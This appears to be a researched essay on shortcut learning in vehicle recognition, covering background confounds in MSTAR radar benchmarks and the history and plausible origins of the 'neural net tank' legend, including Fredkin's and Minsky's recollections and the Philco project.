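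In the standard MSTAR test, researchers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The test images are new, but the radar's depression angle differs by only two degrees and the landscape is much the same. Recent networks score about 99 per cent. If the test images were independent, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. The sample is much larger than Harvey's 22 pictures, but its size doesn't correct for the landscape that the training and test images share.

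English, who worked at a Canadian defence laboratory, used MSTAR to test a commercial classifier called HNeT, which its maker sold as a replacement for neural networks. The test covered three types of vehicle and included individual vehicles that were not in the training set. HNeT correctly classified 95 per cent of the vehicles it accepted as targets, compared with 89 per cent for the program's own baseline. English had also repeated the company's earlier experiments after completely separating the training and test sets and removing identifying information from the image file headers, in case the software was using it.

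He wrote that without a theory to predict performance in new conditions, all evidence of success in target recognition was "entirely anecdotal", even when it came from a well-run test. The only way to know whether a system would work somewhere new, he wrote, was to try it there.

### Hiding the vehicle

Other researchers asked what the high scores on MSTAR depended on. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the question to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the right vehicle more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

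*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on whole images and tested on images with the vehicle, its radar shadow or the clutter blacked out. According to Shaya, blacking out the clutter lowered the score from 98 to 33 per cent, and blacking out the vehicle lowered it to 27. This shows that the trained network needed the clutter to be present, but part of the drop may have occurred because none of the training images showed a vehicle surrounded by black.

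Shaya avoided this difficulty by training a new network for each kind of masked image. A modern network scored 99.1 per cent on whole images. Shaya then blacked out the central 96 by 96 points of every image, in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 points wide. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. A network given only the central 64 by 64 points, which contained the vehicle and the ground close to it, scored 98.5 per cent.

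A little of the 73.3 per cent might still come from the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle three metres high has a radar shadow about 11 metres long, and the tips of the longest shadows may have reached into the frame. The effect is probably small, because the score was only 74.9 per cent when just the central 64 by 64 points were blacked out, which would have left much more shadow visible.

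*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of a network's decision that came from each part of the image. It used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose a network's score for the correct vehicle is 0 with everything hidden, 6 with only the vehicle visible, 4 with only the background visible and 12 with both. Revealing the vehicle adds 6 if it is revealed first and 8 if the background is already visible, an average of 7. Revealing the background adds 4 or 6, an average of 5. The background's share is therefore 5 ÷ 12, or about 42 per cent.

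In eight networks trained on MSTAR, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the highest test score, 98.2 per cent, also had the highest clutter share, 50 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the vehicle. The exact shares depend on what the researchers put in place of a hidden region, but the clutter contributed substantially in every network.

### How grass can identify a tank

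Li and colleagues found two properties of the clutter that helped. One was its brightness compared with the vehicle's, which they expressed as

SCR = 20 log₁₀(average of vehicle ÷ average of clutter)

If the vehicle's average brightness is 40 and the clutter's is 10, the ratio is 12 decibels. The ratio differed between types of vehicle, but each type had about the same ratio in the training and test images. When the researchers changed the clutter's brightness at random, so that all types had similar ratios, the networks relied on the clutter less, though the larger ones still used it considerably. Li and colleagues concluded that the larger networks had learned the clutter's texture, the pattern of stronger and weaker echoes from the ground, which the brightness change had not altered.

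Some of the brightness effect could come from the vehicle. The standard software stretches each image to the same range of grey values, so a vehicle with a very strong echo could make its surroundings darker. But this can't be the main explanation for the 73.3 per cent, because Shaya removed the vehicle first and set the range of grey values from the remaining visible points only. Something in the ground itself differed between vehicle types. All the scenes were flat grassland, but grass varies from place to place, and a vehicle that stays in one spot has the same grass around it at 17 degrees as at 15. Shaya notes that the details of the collection that might settle this are not public.

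MSTAR is still useful despite this effect. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key benchmark of the past three decades, while *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) treats learning from the background as a common pitfall of the dataset.

### Moving to new ground

MSTAR's uniform landscape makes it hard to tell how such a network would perform elsewhere. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they put the test vehicles against different background clutter. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a collection that allows a more direct test, with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. It did so partly because success under MSTAR's ideal conditions could not show that the recognition problem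 was solved.

Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on held-out images from those two scenes and on images from a factory, a city and a wood. The table gives the scores, with the MSTAR results for comparison.

| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle and nearby ground | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
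| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The middle and bottom rows match the tank story fairly closely. The network did very well on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on and very badly on images from new scenes. On the new scenes it did better without most of the background, so what it had learned about the ground was lowering its accuracy.

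The background outside the square accounts for only part of the failure. Removing it raised the score by eight points, but the change of scene had lowered the score by 74. The square measured 80 by 80 pixels, and the typical vehicle needed a box of only 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground and shadow. Some of the remaining loss may come from that ground and shadow, and some from changes in the vehicles' appearance.

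Pretraining on radar images did not help. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It also scored 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2 per cent, six points more than the other network. SARATR-X therefore relied more on the background, a difference that could not be seen in the usual test on whole images.

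In another experiment the misleading clue was the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 types of vehicle from both 15 and 60 degrees and ten types from 15 degrees only, then tested them at 60 degrees. The networks correctly identified the ten types 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent for networks trained without any 60-degree images. They mistook the ten types for one of the other 30 in 89.5 per cent of images, whereas random guessing would have done so in 75 per cent. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the types they were trained on at that angle.

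Shaya recommends that researchers publish the scores for the background alone and for the vehicle alone next to the usual score. This takes two extra training runs for each test.

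## The tank story in print since 1991

By the time DARPA and the Air Force began collecting the MSTAR radar images in 1995, the tank story had already appeared on television and in several publications. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects about 25 versions of it. The versions differ in almost every detail except the tanks, and none traces back to a report of the experiment.

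### From television to the textbooks

The earliest published version is in "The Thinking Machine", an episode of a documentary series that the Boston station WGBH made with the BBC. Foro Histórico COIT's *The Machine That Changed the World*, a Spanish web page outlining the episode, lists an item called "Selective training - tank recognition failure" between a self-driving vehicle and a network that read text aloud. Branwen dates the broadcast to 8 November 1991, while *The Thinking Machine*, a listing on the streaming service Plex, gives 7 December. The dates may be for broadcasts in different countries.

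Branwen takes the episode as a sign that Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, was already telling the story. That is plausible, because Dreyfus published it the next year. But the producers also interviewed Marvin Minsky, who later told his own version, and the outline does not include the teller's name.

The story first appears in print in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), a journal article that Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being another name for neural-network research. In their telling, the army photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. A neural network learned to tell the two sets apart and also passed a test on pictures held back from training,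 but it failed on new pictures of the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day. Many later versions reverse the weather.

Dreyfus (1992) repeated the story in almost the same words in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*. As Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the book dropped the words "the legend of", and so presented the story as history. Dreyfus did add a qualification, writing that the network had "apparently" learned to recognise shadows, but this expresses doubt about the explanation, not about whether the experiment took place.

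Two years later Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell used the story in a tutorial on analysing chemical data with neural networks. They credited *Horizon*, a BBC science programme, without giving an episode title or date. They may have been thinking of the 1991 series, which the BBC co-produced. In their version, as in Dreyfus's, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. A chemistry book published in 2000 repeated their account almost word for word.

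Also in 1994, Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories asked in RISKS Digest (1994), an online bulletin about the dangers of computers, whether anyone knew if the tank story was true or just "urban folklore". His letter was part of a discussion about whether a bank could hide racial discrimination inside a neural network. He had heard that a defence contractor's network found even well-camouflaged tanks but failed when the client supplied new images. According to the story, the pictures with tanks had a different average brightness from those without, in both the training set and the test set. Branwen's catalogue contains no reply to the letter.

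The version with 200 photographs comes from a web page by the programmer Neil Fraser (1998). In his account, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wanted to fit each of its tanks with a camera that would warn the crew of threats. The researchers took 100 pictures of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, and locked half of each set in a vault. The network classified the hidden half correctly, but its answers on a further set that the Pentagon commissioned were "completely random". All the tank pictures had been taken under cloud, and the network had sorted the pictures by the colour of the sky.

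Fraser warned that the story might be apocryphal. Linda Null and Julia Lobur's 2003 textbook on computer organisation presents it as fact, with the same 200 photographs, the same half kept secret and nearly the same closing joke about an expensive machine for telling whether it is sunny. A warning that the story might be untrue was therefore dropped at least twice, once when Dreyfus rewrote his own account and once, it seems, when Null and Lobur borrowed from a web page.

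Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version has the same numbers and weather as Fraser's. He wrote that he had seen the story in several forms, sometimes presented as fact, and had never found an original source.

Other tellers changed the plot more. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with the network controlling robot tanks. In Gordon Rugg's version, from a 2007 statistics book, NATO researchers were embarrassed at a live demonstration. In Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to AI, the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch.

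| Version | Setting and sponsor | Pictures | Misleading cue | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early perceptron days, the army | No number | Shadows (tanks in sun) | Researchers took more pictures in the same wood |
| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | No date, a US defence contractor | No number | Average brightness | The client supplied new images |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s, the Pentagon | 200 | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ordered a new set |
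| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War, US military | No number | Clear publicity pictures against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| Rugg, 2007 | No date, NATO | No number | Sunny Arizona against grey steppe | A demonstration to the military failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date, US Army | 200 | Weather (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Whitby, 2012 | No date, an unnamed team | No number | Angle of the shadows | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |

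### Branwen's case against the story

Branwen concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". One of his reasons is that the versions differ on the decade, the country, the landscape, the kind of camera, and whether the network had to tell tanks from trees, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The story also has many marks of an urban legend: it is funny, it has a moral, it uses the name of a respected institution, and people usually hear it in a class or at a conference.

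His other reason is that no original source has been found. Writers who cite anything cite a recent version such as Dreyfus's, which can't be traced to an earlier source. He contrasts this with another piece of AI folklore, in which the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That story is badly distorted, but it comes from a real document, a 1955 proposal for ten people to work for two months and make "a significant advance" on one or more problems.

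The Dartmouth example weakens the argument from variation because it shows that a story can change a great deal and still have something real behind it. Thirty years of retelling would probably have produced contradictory details whether or not the tank experiment happened, so the contradictions are poor evidence either way. They do show that many tellers were working from memory or inventing, so a detail's presence in one version is not enough reason to rely on it.

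Branwen's catalogue has an even better test case, because its source is known. A 2017 article described a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had built the network the year before and trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions. The article presented this deliberate fault as an accident. The tank story could likewise have come from a real experiment that involved no real failure.

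The same caution applies when details match between versions. Branwen notes that the number of images in the Philco group's 1964 paper matches the number in the tank story. But Dreyfus, Goodacre and Pereira gave no numbers, and the figure of 200 photographs appears in Fraser's version, published 34 years after the Philco paper. The match could easily be a coincidence, unless people had been passing the number on by word of mouth all that time.

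The missing source is stronger evidence, though how strong depends on how likely a real failure was to leave a public record. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that the failure happened, and thinks a real one would have had a one-in-three chance of leaving no trace. The lack of a record then lowers that probability to 25 per cent. Military secrecy makes the lack of a record weaker evidence, and the Army did classify Philco's final reports. Branwen answers that half a century should have been long enough for declassified reports and follow-up work to appear. The 1966 report on the slit scanner partly supports him, since the CIA did release it, but only after 39 years.

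Kaufman gave three further reasons for thinking the story was made up. Even the early tellers called it a legend, although he thought it could have happened only five or ten years before 1992. The story lets the audience feel cleverer than experts who presumably knew their business. And nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. In 2017 he withdrew the point about dates, after a reader sent him the Philco paper and he realised how early the work had begun. The point about experts is also weak, because a competent held-out test does not catch this mistake. On the third point, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that the story came from him.

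Kaufman's search ruled out one candidate, a set of military images that a commenter had suggested. The images were collected at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 1993, after the Dreyfus brothers had published the story.

### Three failures under one name

In both Fraser's and Yudkowsky's versions of the story, the researchers held back half the photographs to check that the network had not simply memorized the rest. The network passed this test, but it had learned a confound that the training and test photographs shared.

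Some versions conflate learning the weather with memorizing the training pictures. In a 2012 book by Dennis Polis, the network fails on the first new pictures it is shown, and Polis blames the weather. That explanation works only if the new pictures were taken on other days. If they were taken on the same two days, cloudy with tanks and clear without, a network that had learned the weather would have classified them all correctly, so its failure would suggest memorizing instead.

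A network can also learn something about its targets that is true only in some conditions. An infrared system, for example, may miss a tank that has cooled after being parked all night. In 2015 a Reddit user recalled a 1980s case that seems to combine this problem with a confound. Missile seekers that did very well on NATO tanks in northern Germany did badly elsewhere, apparently because they were responding to tank-like features in the trees. They also responded to other vehicles in the same forests, but not to tanks in the desert.

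The pattern of wrong answers would help to tell these failures apart. A network that goes only by the weather gives the same answer to every picture taken on the same day. If half of those pictures have tanks, it scores 50 per cent, which fits the "no better than chance" of Yudkowsky's Pentagon test. But its answers would be all "tank" on one day and all "no tank" on another. The Rice lecture describes this pattern correctly, while in Fraser's version the answers look random.

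The decisive test would be to swap the weather, photographing the tanks in the light of the original empty-wood pictures and the empty wood in the light of the original tank pictures. A network that relied on weather alone would get every new picture wrong, while one that had memorized its training set should get about half of them right. Nobody in the Dreyfus, Fraser or Yudkowsky versions tries this. Someone looks through the old photographs and notices the weather, and everyone accepts the explanation. So even if one of these accounts were accurate in every detail, the weather explanation would still be only a good guess.

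### What the story was for

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tank story in an argument about generalization. Researchers agreed that a network should learn from examples of one type and then give the same answer to other things of that type. The brothers asked what counts as the same type. The designer thinks the type is "pictures with tanks", but a network that sorts by shadows is correctly applying a different definition. They concluded that a network would need the size, structure, initial connections and socialization of a human brain to generalize as people do. In the book, Dreyfus wrote that it must share "our commonsense understanding of the world".

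Even if the story is true, it supports less than that. The tank rule and the weather rule fitted the training pictures equally well, and a person asked to sort them without being told about tanks might also have chosen the weather. A few photographs of the empty wood in sunshine would have ruled out the weather rule without giving the network any common sense. Dreyfus also considered designs that exclude unwanted rules in advance, as Philco's Laplacian was meant to exclude overall brightness. His objection to these, which doesn't depend on the tank story, was that the intelligence would then be the designer's and the network would be unable to adapt when the context changed.

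Other writers drew more practical lessons from the story. Goodacre and his colleagues told chemists to choose training and test samples that cover the full range of every relevant property. Fraser thought the real trouble was that nobody could see how a trained network reached its answers, and said this was also why investors distrusted networks for predicting the stock market. According to *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Yudkowsky used the story to warn against giving advanced AI systems their goals by training them on examples.

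In the armed forces, the story became part of an argument about funding. Defense One reported in 2008 that almost everyone in the field had heard it. The article told the story right after saying that sceptics cited the failures of neural networks to hold down funding. Leonid Perlovsky, a physicist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalled that in the 1990s the words "neural networks" were enough to get a project funded. By 2008 he avoided them when he discussed funding. The article does not show that anyone lost a grant because of the story. It describes other causes of the funding problems, including overspending by DARPA, a shortage of training data and distrust of systems that nobody could explain. One project, a network that monitored tank engines, ended in 2002 after what its developer called "a change in command and other things".

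The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, lists the tank story as Incident 29. Its entry, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but names the United States government as the alleged developer, user and victim. An automatic classifier has filed it under AI systems that pursue their own goals. The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011. Branwen's catalogue gives the same date for an online comment by Thom Blake, who had heard the story in a computer ethics class and at conferences, had failed to trace it, and thought it was "probably apocryphal". The database seems to have used the date of this comment as the date of the incident. AI Incident Database (2022) listed the entry as a candidate for removal, but it was still there in 2026.

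### Whether to keep telling it

A teacher can tell the tank story in a minute, and students remember it. Fraser thought it "doesn't really matter" whether the story is true, because it illustrates the problem so well. David Gerhard, who used it in a 2003 report on detecting musical pitch, took the same view. He thought the story was probably apocryphal but the difficulty was real.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and that nobody can learn from a legend how common the mistake is or use it to test a tool for finding the mistake. He also worries that the story makes people complacent. The network in it is a toy whose failure is funny and easy to understand, whereas modern networks work well enough to be used and can fail in ways that nobody can explain. He is more concerned about systems that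 competently pursue a badly chosen objective, a problem that better photographs would not fix.

He also doubts that a modern image network would make this particular mistake. Engineers routinely standardise the brightness of their pictures and train on artificially lightened and darkened copies. They often start from a network that already recognises edges and shapes. They can also plot which parts of a picture influenced a decision, and would see that the tank wasn't among them. This argument is convincing for overall brightness, but less so for his broader view that misleading datasets are not a particularly serious or common problem. Branwen himself cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they tested it on another collection of photographs. Shaya's radar networks lost far more accuracy when the scenes changed.

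Real cases would serve teachers at least as well as the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who knew the story, had students photograph 54 classes of insects one class at a time. He found that his classifier was using the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day, instead of the insects.

Choosing a replacement needs some care, though. When someone retold the tank story on Slashdot (2021), a technology forum, another user recommended a "non-apocryphal" example, networks that judged skin growths cancerous because the picture included a ruler. Branwen lists that case only as a possible example. Doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler is some evidence of cancer and may remain useful in a clinic.

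The Slashdot users were discussing a newly reported military example. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which a program for recognising missiles was right about 25 per cent of the time, though it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. The official who described the test blamed the training data. One Slashdot user suspected that the program had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle and was then tested on something else. If so, it failed because of a change of conditions unrelated to the weather.

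## First-hand recollections and the possible source of the story

The printed versions of the tank story can be traced only to one another. Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky, who both worked in AI in the early 1960s, later described the events behind the story. Two other people remembered hearing it before its first known appearance in print. Fredkin said the story came from him.

### Fredkin's question

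Fredkin's account is one paragraph in a February 2013 email to Yudkowsky, who posted it in the online discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he was at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks. The term probably meant a network with randomly wired connections, like the Mark I. He recalled two pictures of the same field, one with tanks and one without. After the talk he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

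Fredkin's account of seeing the pictures and making the remark is first-hand, although he wrote it down fifty years later. He was guessing at what the net had learned. He did not name the speaker, give the speaker's reply or mention anyone checking his guess. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* infers from this silence that nobody ever proved him right, since he was well connected in a small field and would have heard. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a speaker who later found the fault might not have told the man who had pointed it out in public.

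The guess was a good one if the net worked on unprocessed brightness. Suppose each picture has 400 points, as many as the Mark I had sensors, and the tanks cover 12 of them. The sunlit field has a reading of 8 and the tanks 4, while the empty field under cloud has a reading of 5 everywhere. If the weights are the differences between the two pictures, they are 3 for the 388 points of field and −1 for the 12 points of tank. The gap between the two pictures' scores is then

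388 × 3² + 12 × 1² = 3,504

and the tanks contribute 12 of that, about a third of one per cent. Such a net is almost entirely a light meter. With only two training pictures, nothing would push it towards the tanks.

Fredkin's details agree with Dreyfus's version, in which the army photographed the same wood twice and the tanks were in sunshine. In Yudkowsky's version the tanks were under cloud, so Fredkin was not just repeating that version back to him. But he could have taken the details from Dreyfus's book, which had been in print for two decades.

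### Minsky's two perceptrons

Marvin Minsky told his version to the film-maker Christopher Sykes in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. He began with a different case, in which a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that in one set, a bottom corner of each page had a single whole note, while the other set usually had four quarter notes there. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

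Minsky saw these scores himself, but his memory for detail was loose. He put the notes in the lower left corner and then in the lower right. Italian researchers did have a machine of this type. Kanal's 1972 bibliography, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, lists a paper by Gamba, Palmieri and Sanna on early results with PAPA, a relative of the perceptron. But looking through the scores could show only that the notes differed. The friend would have had to cover the corners and run the machine again to find out whether it relied on the notes, and Minsky did not say that he did.

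The tank case came next, and Minsky was much vaguer about it. "A similar thing happened", he said, at an American research institution. A perceptron distinguished forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without and made no mistakes. A few hours later the researchers were embarrassed to discover that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, and that the machine was just measuring the total light. Minsky named no institution, date or person, and did not say how he knew. He may have heard it from one of the researchers or repeated a story that was already widely told. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also includes a recollection by Tom White that Minsky told some version in classes at MIT around 1997, apparently adding that the results were classified.

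A perceptron could have failed this way. The Mark I's sensors were either on or off. Suppose the readings in a picture are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a sensor switches on above 5. Then 200 of the 400 sensors are on. If the other roll is darker and every reading is lower by 1, only 160 are on. A difference of 40 sensors is easily enough for the machine to learn from when the pictures are otherwise alike.

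Minsky and Fredkin were colleagues at MIT from the late 1960s, so Minsky may have got the story from Fredkin. In that case, a question from the audience had turned into a discovery by the researchers. Alternatively, the two men may have remembered different parts of one event, in which Fredkin asked his question, the speaker checked the film a few hours later, and the cause turned out to be the developing instead of the weather. The tank story would then be essentially true. But neither man mentioned the other's part, and Fredkin, who was claiming credit for the story, had good reason to add that he had been right.

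If there was such a failure, it might well have gone unpublished. Minsky (2011), in *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, complained that researchers hardly ever reported experiments that did not work, partly because a failure could cost them their funding. This weakens Branwen's argument that a real failure would have left reports behind, but the argument still has some force because contractors also wrote reports for their sponsors, and some of those were frank. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, for example, describes over-training and a failed disc memory.

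### Pigeons, and a lecture in 1990

Chris Brew wrote in October 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of neural nets. An anonymous reader told Branwen about hearing of the "tank recognition failure" in 1990, from a lecturer on a master's course who was almost certainly Libor Spacek. Neither claimed to have witnessed anything. Both dates are earlier than the 1991 television broadcast and Dreyfus's 1992 publications. If either date is right, Dreyfus popularized a story that other people were already telling.

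The pigeon version of the story is a problem for Fredkin's claim. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had trained pigeons to steer missiles during the Second World War, so a tale about pigeons and tanks could have arisen without a neural network. The story may have started with pigeons and later been retold with a network. It could equally have started with a network, since the moral works with any learner. Brew's single sentence, written 33 years after the event, is not enough to establish which version came first.

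Branwen also mentions a real case that predates the perceptron. The Soviet army trained dogs to attack German tanks but used Soviet tanks for the training. In battle the dogs went for the Soviet tanks, perhaps because they recognised the fuel. Nobody has connected this case with the tank story, but it shows that an army could have this kind of training problem without a computer.

### Branwen's reconstruction

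Branwen connects Fredkin's email to the Philco project. In this reconstruction, Kanal and Randall gave a talk on their tank work between 1960 and 1963. Fredkin asked whether the network had learned brightness, and they couldn't answer on the spot. People in the audience liked the question and repeated it, and over many retellings people came to describe the possible flaw as a real one. The Philco group never corrected them, because the Army had classified the results and the work had stopped. Later tellers made up the missing parts, such as how the researchers found out. One version eventually reached Dreyfus, and his book gave the story a standard form.

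The place and date fit better than Branwen's account suggests. It does not identify a Philco talk in Los Angeles, but Kanal and Randall gave one there on target detection in aerial photography at the 1964 WESCON electronics convention, 48 and a half years before Fredkin's email. WESCON alternated between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and was in Los Angeles that year. Their better-known 1964 paper was for a conference in Philadelphia. The project also involved tanks and had an Army sponsor, as in the story.

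No known record shows that Fredkin attended the talk. Branwen notes that he had founded an imaging company in the early 1960s and gives its location as Los Angeles. *DECUS Proceedings 1963* (Newman, 1964), from a computer users' society, lists him among the society's committee chairmen for March 1961 to October 1962 as "then BBN", a research firm in Massachusetts. So if he had an office in Los Angeles, it is more likely to have been in 1964 than in 1961. He could still have travelled to a meeting in any year.

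The later date rules out Branwen's suggestion that Fredkin's question may have prompted the Philco group to turn its pictures into black and white, because the group had already done so by August 1964. Its March 1963 report had also explained that the Laplacian would remove overall brightness, so the engineers already knew that brightness could be a problem.

The machine is a poorer match. Fredkin remembered a random net that someone had trained, whereas the Philco engineers calculated their weights and argued against training by trial and error. The reconstruction could still be right, because Fredkin was speaking fifty years later and might have called any early network a random net. The group may also have tried learning machines. Kanal's bibliography includes a 1963 paper by J. S. Bryan called "Experiments in adaptive pattern recognition", and a J. Bryan was one of the engineers on the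 Philco tank study. The title doesn't mention tanks, but "adaptive" was then a common word for machines that learned.

The pictures are harder to explain. Fredkin described two pictures of one field, while Philco's network needed many small samples of tanks and background. Speakers do often show a single pair of slides as an illustration. But Fredkin thought it obvious that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, whereas Branwen found that the photographs in the 1964 paper seemed to have similar lighting. Branwen treats this as a sign that Philco had avoided the mistake, but it also suggests that Fredkin was looking at somebody else's pictures. The reconstruction can be right, and Philco can also have avoided the mistake through similar lighting, only if the slides at the talk were unlike the published pictures.

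Branwen's explanation for the lack of a rebuttal is also weak. Branwen says that the group moved to a different task, but Kanal said only that the promised money went to another group. According to Kanal, the Army classified the project's final reports, but he kept writing about the subject. He and his colleagues published their paper on screening in 1968, and he reviewed someone else's paper on target detection and learning machines in 1969 and wrote surveys of pattern recognition in 1972 and 1974, so he had plenty of chances to deny a rumour about his network. A simpler explanation is that he never heard one, since none of the versions in Branwen's catalogue names Philco.

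Dreyfus did not use the tank story in the 1972 first edition of his book. He had taught at MIT for most of the 1960s and was collecting examples of AI's failures, so the story would have been useful to him. Either he had not heard it or he left it out. The earliest dated telling is Brew's, from 1984, about twenty years after the Los Angeles talk. Fredkin and Minsky could have kept telling the story at MIT in between, but there is no record of anyone telling it in those years.

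Branwen gives Fredkin's anecdote priority because it is set earlier than nearly all the others, but it is one of the latest to be written down, 21 years after Dreyfus's version. Fredkin's memory, late in life, of a remark he made at a conference is decent evidence that he made some such remark, but much weaker evidence that everyone else got the story from him, which he could hardly have known.

### Whether Philco's network could have learned the light

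The introduction to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* states that the research behind the story could not have had this problem, because the researchers "correctly constructed their training dataset to avoid such issues". The body of the essay doesn't support a claim this definite. It remarks tentatively on similar lighting and black-and-white pictures, but doesn't show how the group chose its photographs. The precaution documented in the Philco papers, the Laplacian, is a way of processing pictures, not selecting them.

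Converting the pictures to black and white would not by itself have removed differences in overall brightness. In the Mark I example above, 40 of the on-off sensors changed when the film got darker. The Laplacian does remove these differences, but it preserves the edges of shadows and, with a fixed threshold, differences in contrast.

The Laplacian also amplifies the small random error that film grain adds to each reading. It adds up four neighbours and subtracts four times the centre, so if the errors are independent, their variance grows by a factor of 4 + 4² = 20, and their typical size by √20, or about 4.5. If the typical error is 10 on one roll of film and 15 on a coarser one, and the machine marks a point black when the Laplacian is below −100, grain alone would turn 1.3 per cent of the points on perfectly plain ground black on the first roll and 6.8 per cent on the second. In Philco's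 window of 300 points, that is about 4 black specks on the first roll and 20 on the second.

A network could tell those two rolls apart without detecting tanks. Fast film, which photographers use in poor light, tends to have coarser grain, so the specks could even have been a proxy for the weather. If the threshold was zero, however, about half the points on plain ground would be black on both rolls, and the count would not distinguish the rolls.

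Ground texture is another possibility. A Laplacian picks out furrows, bushes and tufts of grass, and Shaya's radar networks identified vehicles from the ground around them. Philco's window left only a narrow border around the tank, so a tank sample contained little ground, while a background sample was all ground. If the engineers took their tank samples from mown training areas and their background samples from rough country, the network could have learned to reject rough ground without learning much about tanks.

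Most of these risks disappear if the tank and background samples came from the same photographs, but one remains. If all the flights were on sunny days, every tank had a shadow beside it, and the network could have learned the shadow's dark edge as part of the tank. It would then have worked well in sunshine and missed tanks on cloudy days, though sunshine alone would not have made it report tanks on empty ground. An Army demonstration in bad weather could have failed badly for this reason. Kanal's recollection that the method "worked well enough in practice" is evidence against this possibility, though he did not say how varied the conditions were.

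### Other machines

Several other groups had learning machines at the time, and some of those machines resemble Fredkin's "random net" more closely than Philco's does.

| Machine | How it got its weights | Pictures of tanks | Known presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philco network | Calculated from samples | Aerial photographs | Los Angeles, 1964 |
| Cornell's perceptron | Learned from errors, with random wiring | Artificial shapes, perhaps of storage tanks | Philadelphia, 1962 |
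| SRI's MINOS II | Learned from errors | None known | San Francisco, 1963 |
| 1966 slit scanner | Learned from errors | Photographs with varied backgrounds | Probably a paper printed in 1968 |

The wiring of Cornell's Mark I fits the story, and Minsky remembered a perceptron. But its engineers used artificial shapes in their 1962 test, so differences in weather or film development could not have affected the results. The machine also could not handle ordinary photographs. Someone could still have shown it two high-contrast prints, one with tanks and one without, and in that case Fredkin's objection would have been fair.

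MINOS II had the same Army sponsor as the Philco work. Kanal's bibliography lists a 1963 WESCON paper on it by Brain, Forsen, Hall and Rosen. The convention was in San Francisco that year, so Fredkin could have confused the two cities. Minsky's phrase about a research institution also suits the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) better than Philco, which was an electronics company. However, there is no sign that SRI tested the machine on military tanks.

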